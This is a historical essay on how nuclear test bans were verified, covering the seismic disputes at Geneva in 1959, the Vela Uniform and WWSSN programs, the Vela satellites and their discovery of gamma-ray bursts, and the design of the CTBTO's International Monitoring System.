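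Theoretical work also set back the negotiations. At Edward Teller's suggestion, Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had studied how a government might hide an underground test. An ordinary underground explosion crushes and permanently displaces the surrounding rock, which sends out a strong wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure is much lower by the time it reaches the walls, and the rock flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that an explosion twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb might look like one of 1 kt.

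The theory was sound, but the factor of 300 was too pessimistic. An American review panel in March 1959 thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely. Project Cowboy, which set off chemical explosions in cavities in 1960, confirmed the effect but indicated a factor below 300. The cavity was also difficult to build. In 1962 the US government planned one for a 100-ton nuclear explosion and expected the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, although it did not have to keep the project secret.

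### Two readings of the same data

Soviet and American scientists met in Geneva again in November and December 1959, as Technical Working Group II, to discuss the Hardtack data. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth used the transcripts to show how the two sides disagreed about almost every step, from the instruments to the conclusions.

The Soviet delegates objected that the American seismograph, the Benioff, differed from the instrument specified in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, including the Soviet ones, met that specification. The two sides also disagreed about which stations to count. Roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion lies a "shadow zone", where a deep layer of rock that carries seismic waves more slowly spreads and weakens them. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from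 this zone, along with two very low ones from California, which raised the average magnitude of Blanca from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney insisted on using every reading, and the American statistician John Tukey attacked the Soviet procedure as a distortion. Riznichenko had a physical reason for his choice, since the shadow zone is real, but the exclusions also produced the result his government needed.

Each side then fitted a line to its own set of magnitudes. With the yield Y in kilotons, the results were

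American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

For 20 kt, close to the size of Blanca, these formulas nearly agree, giving 4.95 and 5.07. They diverge when extended to small explosions. At 1 kt the logarithm is zero, so the American magnitude is 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. If the American formula was right, a monitoring network had to deal with much weaker signals and with the additional earthquakes that produce signals of that strength.

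The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kt explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviet delegation first estimated 7,400, then 3,000 in its final report. Since the count grows about tenfold for each unit decrease in magnitude, a difference of 0.55 should multiply it by about 3.5, which is close to the ratio between 25,000 and 7,400. The figure of 3,000 must have depended on some further assumption, perhaps a lower estimate of how often earthquakes occur.

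Later data allow a rough check of the two formulas. A relation that seismologists published for Nevada in 1981 gives magnitude 3.92 for 1 kt, almost exactly halfway between the formulas' values. The figure for the main Soviet test site is 4.45, higher than either side had claimed. The Soviet formula was therefore the better guide to explosions on Soviet territory, although it was based on American explosions in Nevada and Soviet scientists had no underground nuclear test of their own to check it against.

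Every scientist at the meeting took his own country's side on these questions. The American delegates varied more in their political views. Latter opposed a test ban and Bethe strongly supported arms control, yet they presented the theory of decoupling together. Barth found no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were poor enough that an honest scientist could reach either answer. The group broke up without a joint conclusion.

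### What magnitude 4.75 meant

In February 1960 the United States proposed to get around the problem with a treaty that would ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and leave smaller ones for later. In March the Soviet Union accepted this threshold, provided that all three countries also observed a moratorium on tests below it, but it did not agree to a quota of inspections.

A limit in magnitudes is convenient because seismometers measure magnitude directly, but the governments cared about yield. Richards and Zavales compare what 4.75 meant under the relation that Romney apparently used in 1959 with what it meant under two later ones:

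| Relation | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Nevada, as understood in 1959 | about 19 kt |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, published in 1981 | about 10 kt |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Semipalatinsk, published in 1992 | about 2.5 kt |

For Semipalatinsk, for example, log Y = (4.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 0.4, so Y is about 2.5 kt. The proposed treaty would have limited Soviet tests there to a quarter of the yield it allowed in Nevada, although the Americans thought they were offering everyone the same limit of about 20 kt. The American formula from Technical Working Group II would have given about 13 kt for Semipalatinsk, so even the Americans had not settled on one answer.

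An early hint of this difference came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia. Soviet scientists reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5 kt explosion under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter did not believe them, because they had given no details. Richards and Zavales now consider the report about right.

The Americans learned the same lesson from Gnome, a 3-kt device they fired in salt in New Mexico in December 1961. They had expected salt to weaken the signal, but it was stronger than that of the 5-kt Logan explosion. Seismologists also located Gnome so far from its true position that inspectors would have missed it under the search area the Soviet Union had proposed. They estimated its depth at 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, and under the proposed rules an event that deep would have counted as an earthquake. Seismologists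 could fix such errors by correcting for the local rock, but only where they already had well-located events to calibrate with, and they had few of those for the Soviet Union.

### The Berkner panel and Vela Uniform

James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, had responded to the Hardtack results by appointing a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find out whether the Geneva system could work better without more manned posts. The panel, which reported in March 1959, thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic for decoupling.

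The panel recommended increasing the seismometers at each post from 10 to 100 and adding unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which it expected to identify 98 per cent of 1-kt events. It also recommended research on seismometers in deep boreholes, modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing observatories, and a series of explosions for calibration. It proposed about $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years for the explosions. Until then, national support for pure seismology in the United States had been about $0.7 million a year.

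The Department of Defense started the program, called Vela, in September 1959 through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The seismic part was Vela Uniform; another part developed satellites to watch for explosions in space. According to *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), spending on the seismic part rose from $10 million in its first year to a rate of about $66 million in the next, making it the largest earth sciences project then under way in the country. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, an average of about $20 million a year, or nearly thirty times the old level. ARPA's seismic budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

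Part of the money paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN), which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built. Before 1960 observatories used different instruments, which made their records hard to compare, and most of the paper records stayed at the observatories that made them. The Survey gave each participating observatory the same set of seismographs, which recorded continuously on photographic paper. It installed the first set in 1961 and had equipped 75 stations by 1964. The network eventually grew to about 125 stations.

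The network had no stations in the Soviet Union, the rest of the Eastern Bloc, China or France. Lund Jacobsen reports in *Seismograph Diplomacy* (2020) that the Americans presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic seismology and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose.

The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network let seismologists compare earthquakes all over the world on identical instruments. The results gave important support to the theory of global tectonics, which explains earthquakes and mountain ranges by the movement of large plates of the earth's surface. The old records remain useful enough that Peterson and Hutt (2014) published a guide, *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network*, for scientists who want to work with them online.

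Six of the network's stations also recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear test, on 11 October 1961, as did a Swedish station. Someone in the West apparently identified the test correctly at the time, but few people heard of it. When the AEC announced another Soviet underground test in February 1962, the press reported it as the first, and the mistake persisted into the 1980s.

### Arrays

The other large investment was in arrays, groups of seismometers whose records analysts add together. The United States planned seven small arrays on the Geneva pattern, beginning at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, and later built the much larger LASA (Large Aperture Seismic Array) in Montana. It also helped pay for NORSAR in Norway.

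An array works because the signal is alike at every sensor while the noise is not. Suppose that a wave produces a signal of size s at each of N sensors, and that the noise at each has a typical size σ. The wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, so analysts first shift the records until the signals line up. Added together, the signals come to Ns. The noise is as likely to be up as down at any moment, so much of it cancels. For independent noise it is the squares that add up, to Nσ², which gives the sum a typical size of √N × σ. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

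Ns / (√N × σ) = √N × (s/σ)

Increasing the number of sensors from 10 to 100, as the Berkner panel wanted, improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √10, or about 3.2, which is a gain of 0.5 on the magnitude scale. The President's Science Advisory Committee had estimated "a factor of 3" in December 1958. If noise is all that limits detection, the Semipalatinsk formula implies that the larger array can detect explosions with between a fifth and a quarter of the smallest yield that 10 sensors can detect.

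The required time shifts depend on where the wave comes from. Analysts can choose shifts that make the array most sensitive to signals from a particular region, and waves from other directions then partly cancel, as noise does.

The square-root rule fails when sensors share their noise, for instance because the same ocean waves shake all of them. If the noise at any two sensors has a correlation r, the improvement is

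√( N / (1 + (N − 1)r) )

If the noise at different sensors has a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 3 instead of 10, and adding more sensors cannot raise that factor above 3.2. Designers therefore have to place the sensors far enough apart for the noise to differ but close enough for the signal to keep its shape from one to the next.

### How the comprehensive ban failed

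Vela's early results mostly strengthened the case for a ban. Seismometers in deep boreholes had five to ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of those on the surface. Better records also lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40; the old figure was an extrapolation from the records of two years, 1932 and 1936. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the number of Soviet events above that magnitude that would remain unidentified fell from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15. Less favourably, an explosion in loose, dry sediment produced only a seventh of the signal of one in the volcanic rock of the Nevada site, although it would probably leave a visible crater.

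In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a complete ban with no magnitude threshold, and offered a partial ban as an alternative. By then the main dispute was over the number of inspections on Soviet territory. The United States had asked for 20 a year and came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was prepared to consider 6 or even 5. Khrushchev would accept 2 or 3. The two sides also discussed placing sealed automatic seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted 7 and the Soviets offered 3. The talks ended in January 1963.

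Without a threshold, the Americans expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors picked among them at random, 10 visits would give a single secret test a 13 to 20 per cent chance of being inspected, and 3 visits a 4 to 6 per cent chance. Both ranges are low, but inspectors with good intelligence would do better than random selection, and a government planning several tests would run the risk each time. Even if inspectors visited the right site, they were far from certain to find the evidence.

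In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty the three governments signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification provisions, because each side could rely on its national technical means. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards, including an extensive underground testing program and better monitoring of Soviet tests.

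Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, about one a week. These tests gave seismologists a large number of explosions to study, which the experts of 1958 had lacked.

### A better method, too late

First motion turned out to be a poor way to identify earthquakes because the P wave often emerges so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell whether the ground first moved up or down. Seismologists replaced this method with a comparison of P waves and surface waves.

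In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared earthquakes and explosions whose regional waves were equally strong. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. A later study put the surface-wave magnitude of an explosion in the Aleutian Islands at 3.9, compared with about 6.1 for an earthquake with an equally strong P wave. By 1971 other seismologists had shown in Nevada that this method of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes worked below magnitude 4.

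With records from the WWSSN, seismologists could apply this method worldwide down to magnitude 4.5. They could classify 90 per cent of events above that size as earthquakes because these were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and they could classify the rest by their surface waves. At Semipalatinsk, magnitude 4.5 corresponds to a little over 1 kt.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. They add that the WWSSN would have needed more stations to detect events in Eurasia reliably. They estimate that the Geneva network would have extended monitoring to magnitude 3, about ten times better than the stated goal. However, they judge monitoring against the threshold treaty of the early 1960s. A complete ban has no lower limit, and tests well below a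 kiloton or in a cavity would still have been hard to identify.

### Was detection the real obstacle?

The private record gives some support to the view that the ban failed because the United States could not verify it. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) records conclusions that American and British experts agreed in secret in March 1962. They concluded that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify shallow earthquakes there only at large magnitudes, and that there was no prospect of identifying an explosion by seismic means alone. American officials were telling each other much the same as they told the Soviet side. Bethe also supported the theory of decoupling even though this damaged a treaty he wanted, which is hard to explain as politics.

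On the other view, detection gave people who wanted to keep testing a respectable reason to oppose a ban. In December 1958, before Killian's panel had examined the Hardtack data, the AEC was using them to argue that a treaty should cover only the atmosphere for the time being. At the meeting where officials discussed the data, Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, agreed that if the talks had to collapse, it would look best for the United States if they collapsed over controls. The Joint Chiefs told the government in April 1963 that American superiority required energetic testing in all environments, an objection that better seismometers would not have answered. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have ratified even the comprehensive treaty that the United States had proposed.

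Supporters of a ban could also let their hopes affect their science. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the scientists who advised Eisenhower around the time of the Geneva conference qualified their answers less carefully than the evidence required. The Soviet government had its own reason to refuse inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was.

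The uncertainty about detection was real in 1959, when there were only a few explosions to learn from. It explains less of the outcome in 1963, after Vela had removed most of the unidentified events above the old threshold and the negotiators were only a few inspections apart. By then, a larger network might have led the Americans to ask for fewer inspections, but it would not have changed the minds of those who wanted to keep testing. The same argument returned in the 1980s, when the two governments renegotiated verification for two other test treaties. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, conclude that people again misused technical arguments to keep nuclear testing going.

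## The Vela satellites

The twelve Vela satellites monitored space and, from 1967, the atmosphere for nuclear explosions. The United States launched them in six pairs between October 1963 and April 1970 and switched off the last one in 1984. ARPA ran them under the name Vela Hotel, as part of the Vela program, which also included its seismic research. They recorded dozens of explosions in the atmosphere but never a confirmed violation of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so it is hard to tell how much they achieved.

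### From study to launch

The Geneva experts of 1958 discussed several ways of detecting explosions at very high altitudes. As Scoville reported, they recommended none because there had been so few such explosions to learn from. Later that year the nuclear powers stopped testing, relying only on promises, and some American officials worried that the Soviet Union might test in secret.

A Panel on High Altitude Detection, led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, advised Killian, the president's science adviser. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) contains the panel's recommendations of March 1959. The panel wanted engineering work on a detection system to continue whatever the government decided about nuclear testing. It also asked for a study of how to collect intelligence on Soviet space tests if they remained legal, so it saw a use for the system with or without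 a treaty. Finally, it asked for more measurements of the natural radiation in space, which scientists had only begun to explore.

In 1959 two AEC weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, studied satellite detection in a joint group called the Buzzer Committee, while ARPA ran a broader study. The two efforts merged later that year, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). ARPA managed the program, the Air Force bought the satellites and rockets, Los Alamos designed the radiation detectors, and Sandia designed the electronics that processed their signals.

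The cost was uncertain. In 1960, after succeeding Killian, Kistiakowsky wrote in *Memorandum for the Record by Kistiakowsky* that a system of high-altitude satellites would cost on the order of $1 billion. He was attracted by a Lockheed proposal that might cost a tenth as much. Four satellites only 500 kilometres up would detect gamma rays from radioactive fragments that a nearby explosion left in the upper atmosphere, and would carry simple X-ray detectors for explosions further out. The government still chose high orbits, which had the advantage of lying beyond the Van Allen belts, where the Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles that can set off a detector.

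Los Alamos flew prototype detectors on small rockets in 1959 and on Air Force missiles from 1960. The Air Force gave the satellite contract to the company later known as TRW and tied the company's profit to results. Axtell and Potter (1965) report in *Some Contributions of the Vela Satellite Program in Space Research* that the fee could range from 1.55 to 14.9 per cent, depending partly on how long the satellites kept working as a pair.

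The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963, and the first pair of Vela satellites launched from Cape Canaveral on the night of 16 October. Sandia and the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems* both give that date. Los Alamos gives 17 October, probably because it was already the next day in Greenwich.

Grant (2020), in *Cold War watchmen*, a history published by Los Alamos, claims that the treaty would not have happened without Vela. This is doubtful because three governments had signed and ratified the treaty before any Vela satellite flew, and the first launches were experiments to test whether the method worked. At most, the plan for the satellites helped win support for the treaty. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in August 1963 that a pair would be launched within two months.

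### Detecting an explosion in space

A nuclear explosion heats the bomb's material to about ten million degrees within a microsecond, and matter that hot radiates mostly X-rays. Near the ground, the air absorbs the X-rays within a few metres and becomes a fireball. Space has no air to absorb them, so they spread in all directions, along with gamma rays and neutrons from the nuclear reactions.

The atmosphere absorbs all of this radiation before it can reach instruments on the ground. But Panofsky (1959), in *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian*, reported that ground stations could still detect even a small explosion up to 100,000 kilometres away by its visible light and by the glow that its X-rays would cause in the upper air. This applied only to unshielded bombs, and a tester might hide the X-rays behind a shield. Panofsky's working group also wanted some further signal before it would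 identify an explosion.

The radiation weakens with distance. If an explosion releases energy E, the energy that reaches each square metre of a detector at distance r is

F = E / (4πr²)

A detector that needs a minimum F can therefore detect an explosion at a distance proportional to √E. It can detect a 100 kt explosion ten times as far away as a 1 kt explosion, so a detection range is hard to interpret without a yield. Grant gives Vela a range of 200 million miles, about twice the distance to the Sun. Before the launch, McNamara conceded that the Soviet Union might be able to conduct a test 20 million miles away without being detected.

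Each of the early satellites had 20 faces and 12 corners, with an X-ray detector at every corner. X-rays from any explosion within range would reach at least four detectors at once, whereas a stray particle would usually hit only one, so the electronics checked for simultaneous signals. A gamma-ray signal at the same moment would support the identification, and neutrons would support it further. Other instruments measured the electrons and protons around the satellite so analysts could subtract their effect.

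The designers also considered a bomb exploded behind a thick shield or on the far side of the Moon. Bonnell and Klebesadel (1996), in *A Brief History of the Discovery of Cosmic Gamma-Ray Bursts*, explain that the gamma-ray detectors could look for a delayed signal. The radioactive debris would expand rapidly into a cloud too large to hide and keep emitting gamma rays after the initial flash.

The Vela satellites flew in pairs on opposite sides of the Earth because a single satellite would have had a blind spot behind the planet. At distance r from the centre of the Earth, whose radius is R, a satellite has a view of a fraction (1 − R/r)/2 of the surface. The Velas flew about 112,000 kilometres up, so r was between 18 and 19 times R and each had 47 per cent of the surface in view. Two satellites exactly opposite each other miss a narrow strip of the surface between their views, but the hidden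 region reaches up only about nine kilometres, so the Earth could not hide an explosion in space from both.

One rocket carried both satellites into a long elliptical orbit. About 19 hours after launch, one fired its motor and entered a circular orbit, while the other went round the ellipse again. The second fired its motor 56 hours after launch, when the two were about 140 degrees apart. Small differences in speed then changed the gap.

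### The double flash

The fourth pair, launched in April 1967, could also detect explosions in the atmosphere. These satellites kept one side facing the Earth and carried bhangmeters, light sensors that the United States had first used to measure its own atmospheric tests. A bhangmeter records how the brightness of a flash changes, starting a fraction of a millisecond after the flash begins.

An atmospheric nuclear explosion below about 30 kilometres flashes twice. Barasch (1979), in *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion*, explained the process using a 19-kt test in Nevada as an example. The hot air drives out a shock wave, a thin shell of compressed air that glows intensely and blocks the light from inside it. The shell cools as it expands, but at first its growing surface has the larger effect, so the flash brightens to its first peak after about 0.3 milliseconds. Cooling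 then dominates, and the light fades to a minimum at 12 milliseconds.

By then the shell has cooled enough to become transparent, and light from the hotter interior starts to escape. The flash brightens again to a second peak at about 130 milliseconds, then fades as the interior cools. The second pulse lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and contains about 99 per cent of the light energy.

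The minimum and the second peak come later in larger explosions, so their timing gives an estimate of the yield. Cloud can dim a flash without changing when it peaks, which gives timing an advantage over brightness.

Barasch called the signature unmistakable. A 1-kt explosion radiates about a trillion joules in half a second, with a peak power of about 4 trillion watts. The closest match he could construct from lightning, an ordinary stroke followed by an exceptionally long and powerful one, would have a peak 400 times weaker.

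The double flash of a nuclear explosion distinguishes it from lightning, but a small object close to the satellite can reflect enough sunlight to look like a powerful distant flash, and a sensor can malfunction. Each satellite had two light sensors, called bhangmeters, which should give consistent readings for a distant flash but may give different ones for something nearby. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, report hundreds of thousands of non-nuclear triggers, such as lightning and cosmic rays, and around a hundred signals that nobody could explain. Most of the unexplained signals looked little like a nuclear double flash, though scientists still dispute whether one flash in 1979 was a nuclear test.

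### Long service and successors

The first satellites had a design life of six months, but each worked for at least ten times as long. According to *Vela*, an entry in the online Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles, this allowed the government to cancel two further launches of the original type. The six later satellites had a design life of 18 months. The last of them was still working when the Air Force switched it off on 27 September 1984, more than 15 years after its launch.

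Not everything on board lasted as well. Wright and De Geer describe a memory fault that made one satellite lose the second half of each bhangmeter record from July 1972 until March 1978. For all but the smallest explosions, that half contained most of the second pulse. In December 1977 that satellite's twin ran out of the propellant it needed to keep facing the Earth and could no longer monitor the atmosphere.

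By 1984 the satellites had returned data from about 40 events, according to *VELA* (1993), a review in *Acta Astronautica*. Most were presumably French and Chinese tests, since neither country had joined the treaty and both kept testing in the atmosphere. If the bhangmeters triggered falsely 200,000 times, about one trigger in 5,000 came from a nuclear explosion. The network was usable only because analysts could dismiss nearly all the false triggers by the shape of the flash.

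ARPA handed the program to the Air Force in 1971. Conner (1977) reports in *Detection of Nuclear Explosions from Satellites and Space Physics Research* that the Air Force was by then moving the task to another of its programs. The replacement sensors went on Defense Support Program satellites, which detect missile launches, and later on the navigation satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS). Los Alamos says that every GPS satellite now carries such sensors. Sharing a satellite protects the monitoring from budget cuts, since a government that wants navigation will keep launching the satellites even if nobody tests a bomb for decades.

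### An unknown source of gamma rays

Ray Klebesadel, a Los Alamos physicist, took charge of Vela's X-ray and gamma-ray instruments in 1965. He kept files of events that had triggered the detectors but were clearly not nuclear explosions. In 1969, while looking through old data, he and his colleague Roy Olson found that satellites of two generations had responded to the same event on 2 July 1967.

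*The Universe's Brightest Mystery* (Dickman, 2026) explains why such an event did not look like a bomb. A bomb produces one sharp pulse of gamma rays lasting about a microsecond, while these signals rose and fell irregularly over seconds or longer. But the early satellites had many false triggers, and their clocks were too coarse to show where the radiation came from.

The satellites launched in 1969 and 1970 had better timing. If two satellites are a distance d apart and a burst comes from an angle θ to the line between them, it reaches one of them later by a time Δt, where

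cos θ = cΔt / d

and c is the speed of light. Light took about 0.8 seconds to cross the whole orbit. If a burst reached two satellites on opposite sides of the orbit 0.4 seconds apart, cos θ was 0.5 and θ was 60 degrees. This limits the source to a circle on the sky. A third satellite gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, one of them the true direction and the other its mirror image.

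Klebesadel, Strong and Olson (1973), in *Observations of Gamma-Ray Bursts of Cosmic Origin*, used this method on 16 bursts recorded between July 1969 and July 1972. The directions ruled out the Sun as the source. The bursts reached the satellites at different times, so some satellites were nearer the source than others, but all measured about the same total energy. The source must therefore have been much further away than the satellites were from one another, at least several million kilometres. The neutron and charged-particle detectors had registered nothing unusual, which made both a bomb and a shower of particles less likely.

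To reduce false triggers, the engineers made the detectors on the last pair of satellites somewhat less sensitive, so some weaker bursts may have gone unrecorded. Over two years these two satellites made only 47 records, of which 22 were responses to the 16 bursts.

After finding the 1967 event, the team waited four years to publish because it wanted more bursts and better directions. The delay is sometimes attributed to secrecy, and Grant (2020), in *The mystery flash that changed astrophysics*, suggests that the discovery had to be declassified. But Klebesadel, who was on the team, and Bonnell write that neither the data nor the discovery was ever classified. Astronomers later traced many bursts to massive stars collapsing into black holes in distant galaxies, and Vela's successors detect about one a day.

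An estimate of Vela's false alarms made before launch could not have included gamma-ray bursts, because nobody knew they existed. The analysts could recognise the bursts as something new because they knew in detail what a bomb's signal should look like, and because Klebesadel had kept records that were no use for the network's main task.

### Valuing a watch that found no violation

No state is known to have exploded a nuclear device in space since 1962, the year before the first Vela launch. The satellites may have deterred a government from testing there, or perhaps none intended to. Either way, they could have been useful by reassuring the United States that the treaty was holding.

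Ian Strong, one of the discoverers of the gamma-ray bursts, favours the deterrence explanation. In December 1965 Vela's scientists published details of their instruments and data from the first six satellites in an engineering journal, and Strong recalls that his colleagues wanted Soviet scientists to see that the system worked. He told Grant that "the Russians never did cheat". Publication met one condition for deterrence, that the other side knows about the network. But the Soviet Union would also have held no tests in space if it had no wish to, so the absence of tests doesn't show which explanation is right.

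Few governments would probably have been tempted to test secretly in deep space. In 1960 Kistiakowsky guessed that a ban on such tests could last for years without fear of evasion, because they were so costly and difficult. McNamara said each successful test would take years of preparation and hundreds of millions of dollars, and after 1963 the Soviet Union could still legally test underground. A test closer to the Earth would have been easier, as the United States and the Soviet Union had both shown before the treaty, but ground stations also had some chance of detecting it. Vela therefore added most to detection in deep space, where cheating was least attractive. It may still have helped deter cheating there by forcing a potential violator to plan for greater distances or heavier shielding.

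Reassurance can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance that a state tests secretly in space during a year, and d the chance that the network detects it. After a year with no detection, the chance that a test took place anyway is

P(test given silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

An official who began with p at 5 per cent and trusted the network to detect 90 per cent of tests would end the year with p at about 0.5 per cent. If d were only 50 per cent, p would end at about 2.6 per cent. If the official had started with p at 0.1 per cent, the network could have lowered it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

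The true value of d is uncertain because Vela's space detectors never had a nuclear explosion in space to detect. The French and Chinese tests showed that the bhangmeters worked. Operators could test the X-ray and gamma-ray detectors only with radioactive sources, artificial light flashes and natural radiation. These are useful checks, but they do not reproduce a nuclear explosion, let alone a shielded one.

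American officials needed reassurance about secret testing. In 1961 a government panel could not say whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret since November 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*. Much of that doubt was about underground tests, and no satellite could have resolved it. Better monitoring was still one of the safeguards that the United States attached to ratifying the 1963 treaty, and Conner lists Vela as a contribution to that safeguard. Reassurance is therefore the best documented of Vela's benefits, but this evidence does not establish that the treaty would have failed without the satellites.

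Soviet records could provide a better test of deterrence. If officials rejected a proposal for a secret space test because they feared American satellites would detect it, that would be strong evidence of deterrence, whereas a rejection because of cost, or no proposals at all, would support Kistiakowsky's guess. Historians could also compare how states behaved when coverage was better and worse, for example before and after the Velas' view of the atmosphere deteriorated in 1977. That comparison would work only for governments that knew coverage had worsened, and its result would depend on what caused the disputed flash of 1979. To test whether the satellites provided reassurance, historians could check American records for whether senators mentioned them when explaining their votes, and whether later presidents cited the lack of Vela detections to resist calls for new atmospheric tests.

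## The International Monitoring System: design and construction

The Vela satellites belonged to one government, which decided who saw their data. The International Monitoring System (IMS), the CTBT's network, will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, and every state that has signed the treaty can obtain the data. A Preparatory Commission of the signatory states runs the network from Vienna. It usually goes by the name Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), although that organisation will formally exist only once the treaty is in force.

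### The Group of Scientific Experts

On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how states could pool seismic data to verify a test ban. Fifteen years later there was still no comprehensive ban, but the Group was still meeting. It had reached its thirty-second session, under Ola Dahlman of Sweden, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

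The Geneva experts of 1958 had designed a network in under eight weeks, with data from a single underground nuclear explosion, but the Group had time to try out its design. The Group distinguished two levels of data. Level I consisted of a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and Level II was the recorded waveform. A report from the Group to the Conference on Disarmament included a draft manual for international data centres and instructions for a trial of the whole system.

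Three trials followed, as Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story*. The first, in late 1984, concentrated on Level I data, and the second, in 1991, added waveforms. The third, GSETT-3, involved 60 countries and began continuous operation on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating the treaty. A prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, collected the data. By October 1999 it had detected more than 82,000 events (Porth, 1999), or nearly 50 a day, most of them earthquakes.

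The GSETT-3 trial gradually became the IMS. In 1996 the Group urged the Conference on Disarmament not to let operation lapse during the transition. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and a week later station operators worldwide made coordinated changes to match the treaty's seismic network (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996). The CTBTO's 1997 budget included $8.2 million for the IMS, $6 million of it for seismic stations. It also covered a communications line between Arlington and Vienna. *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, by North and Stead, dates the end of the trial to 20 February 2000, when the Vienna centre took over.

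Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods planned for the IMS, largely because of the Group's two decades of preparatory work. The other three were much less developed when the treaty committed states to building them.

The treaty fixes the number of stations of each type and their locations. This spared the organisation an argument over every site, and it prevents a majority of members from crowding stations around a country they distrust. It also makes the network rigid, because CTBTO cannot simply build in a neighbouring country if a host government delays. The Commission has approved adjustments to some of the original coordinates, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

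### What each technology adds

The table's station counts come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its figures for data availability, the share of expected data that arrived, come from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Facility | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
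| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 95.5% (particles) |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | – |
| Total | 337 | 307 | – |

Primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. Auxiliary stations supply segments on request, which help analysts locate an event more precisely. The planned total of 170 stations is close to the 160 to 170 control posts that the experts proposed in 1958, though each host country now owns and staffs its stations. Seismic waves arrive within seconds to tens of minutes, sooner than any other signal the IMS uses, and they may be the only prompt sign of a well-contained underground explosion.

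Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough for all the oceans because sound can cross an ocean with little loss in a layer of seawater about a kilometre down. Sound travels slowest in this layer, so waves that stray upwards or downwards bend back into it. Some stations use underwater microphones on long cables and are expensive to repair. CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* describes a pledge of up to $25.5 million to rebuild one station in the French Southern Territories.

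Infrasound stations detect explosions in the air. Each has between 4 and 15 sensitive barometers spread over several square kilometres. Infrasound can circle the globe in about 40 hours, and when a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, stations in Alaska recorded its signal three times as it went round. Pierrick Mialle, a CTBTO specialist, said that infrasound might be the only sound or seismic signal from an above-ground test (Oleson, 2015, *Beyond the bomb*).

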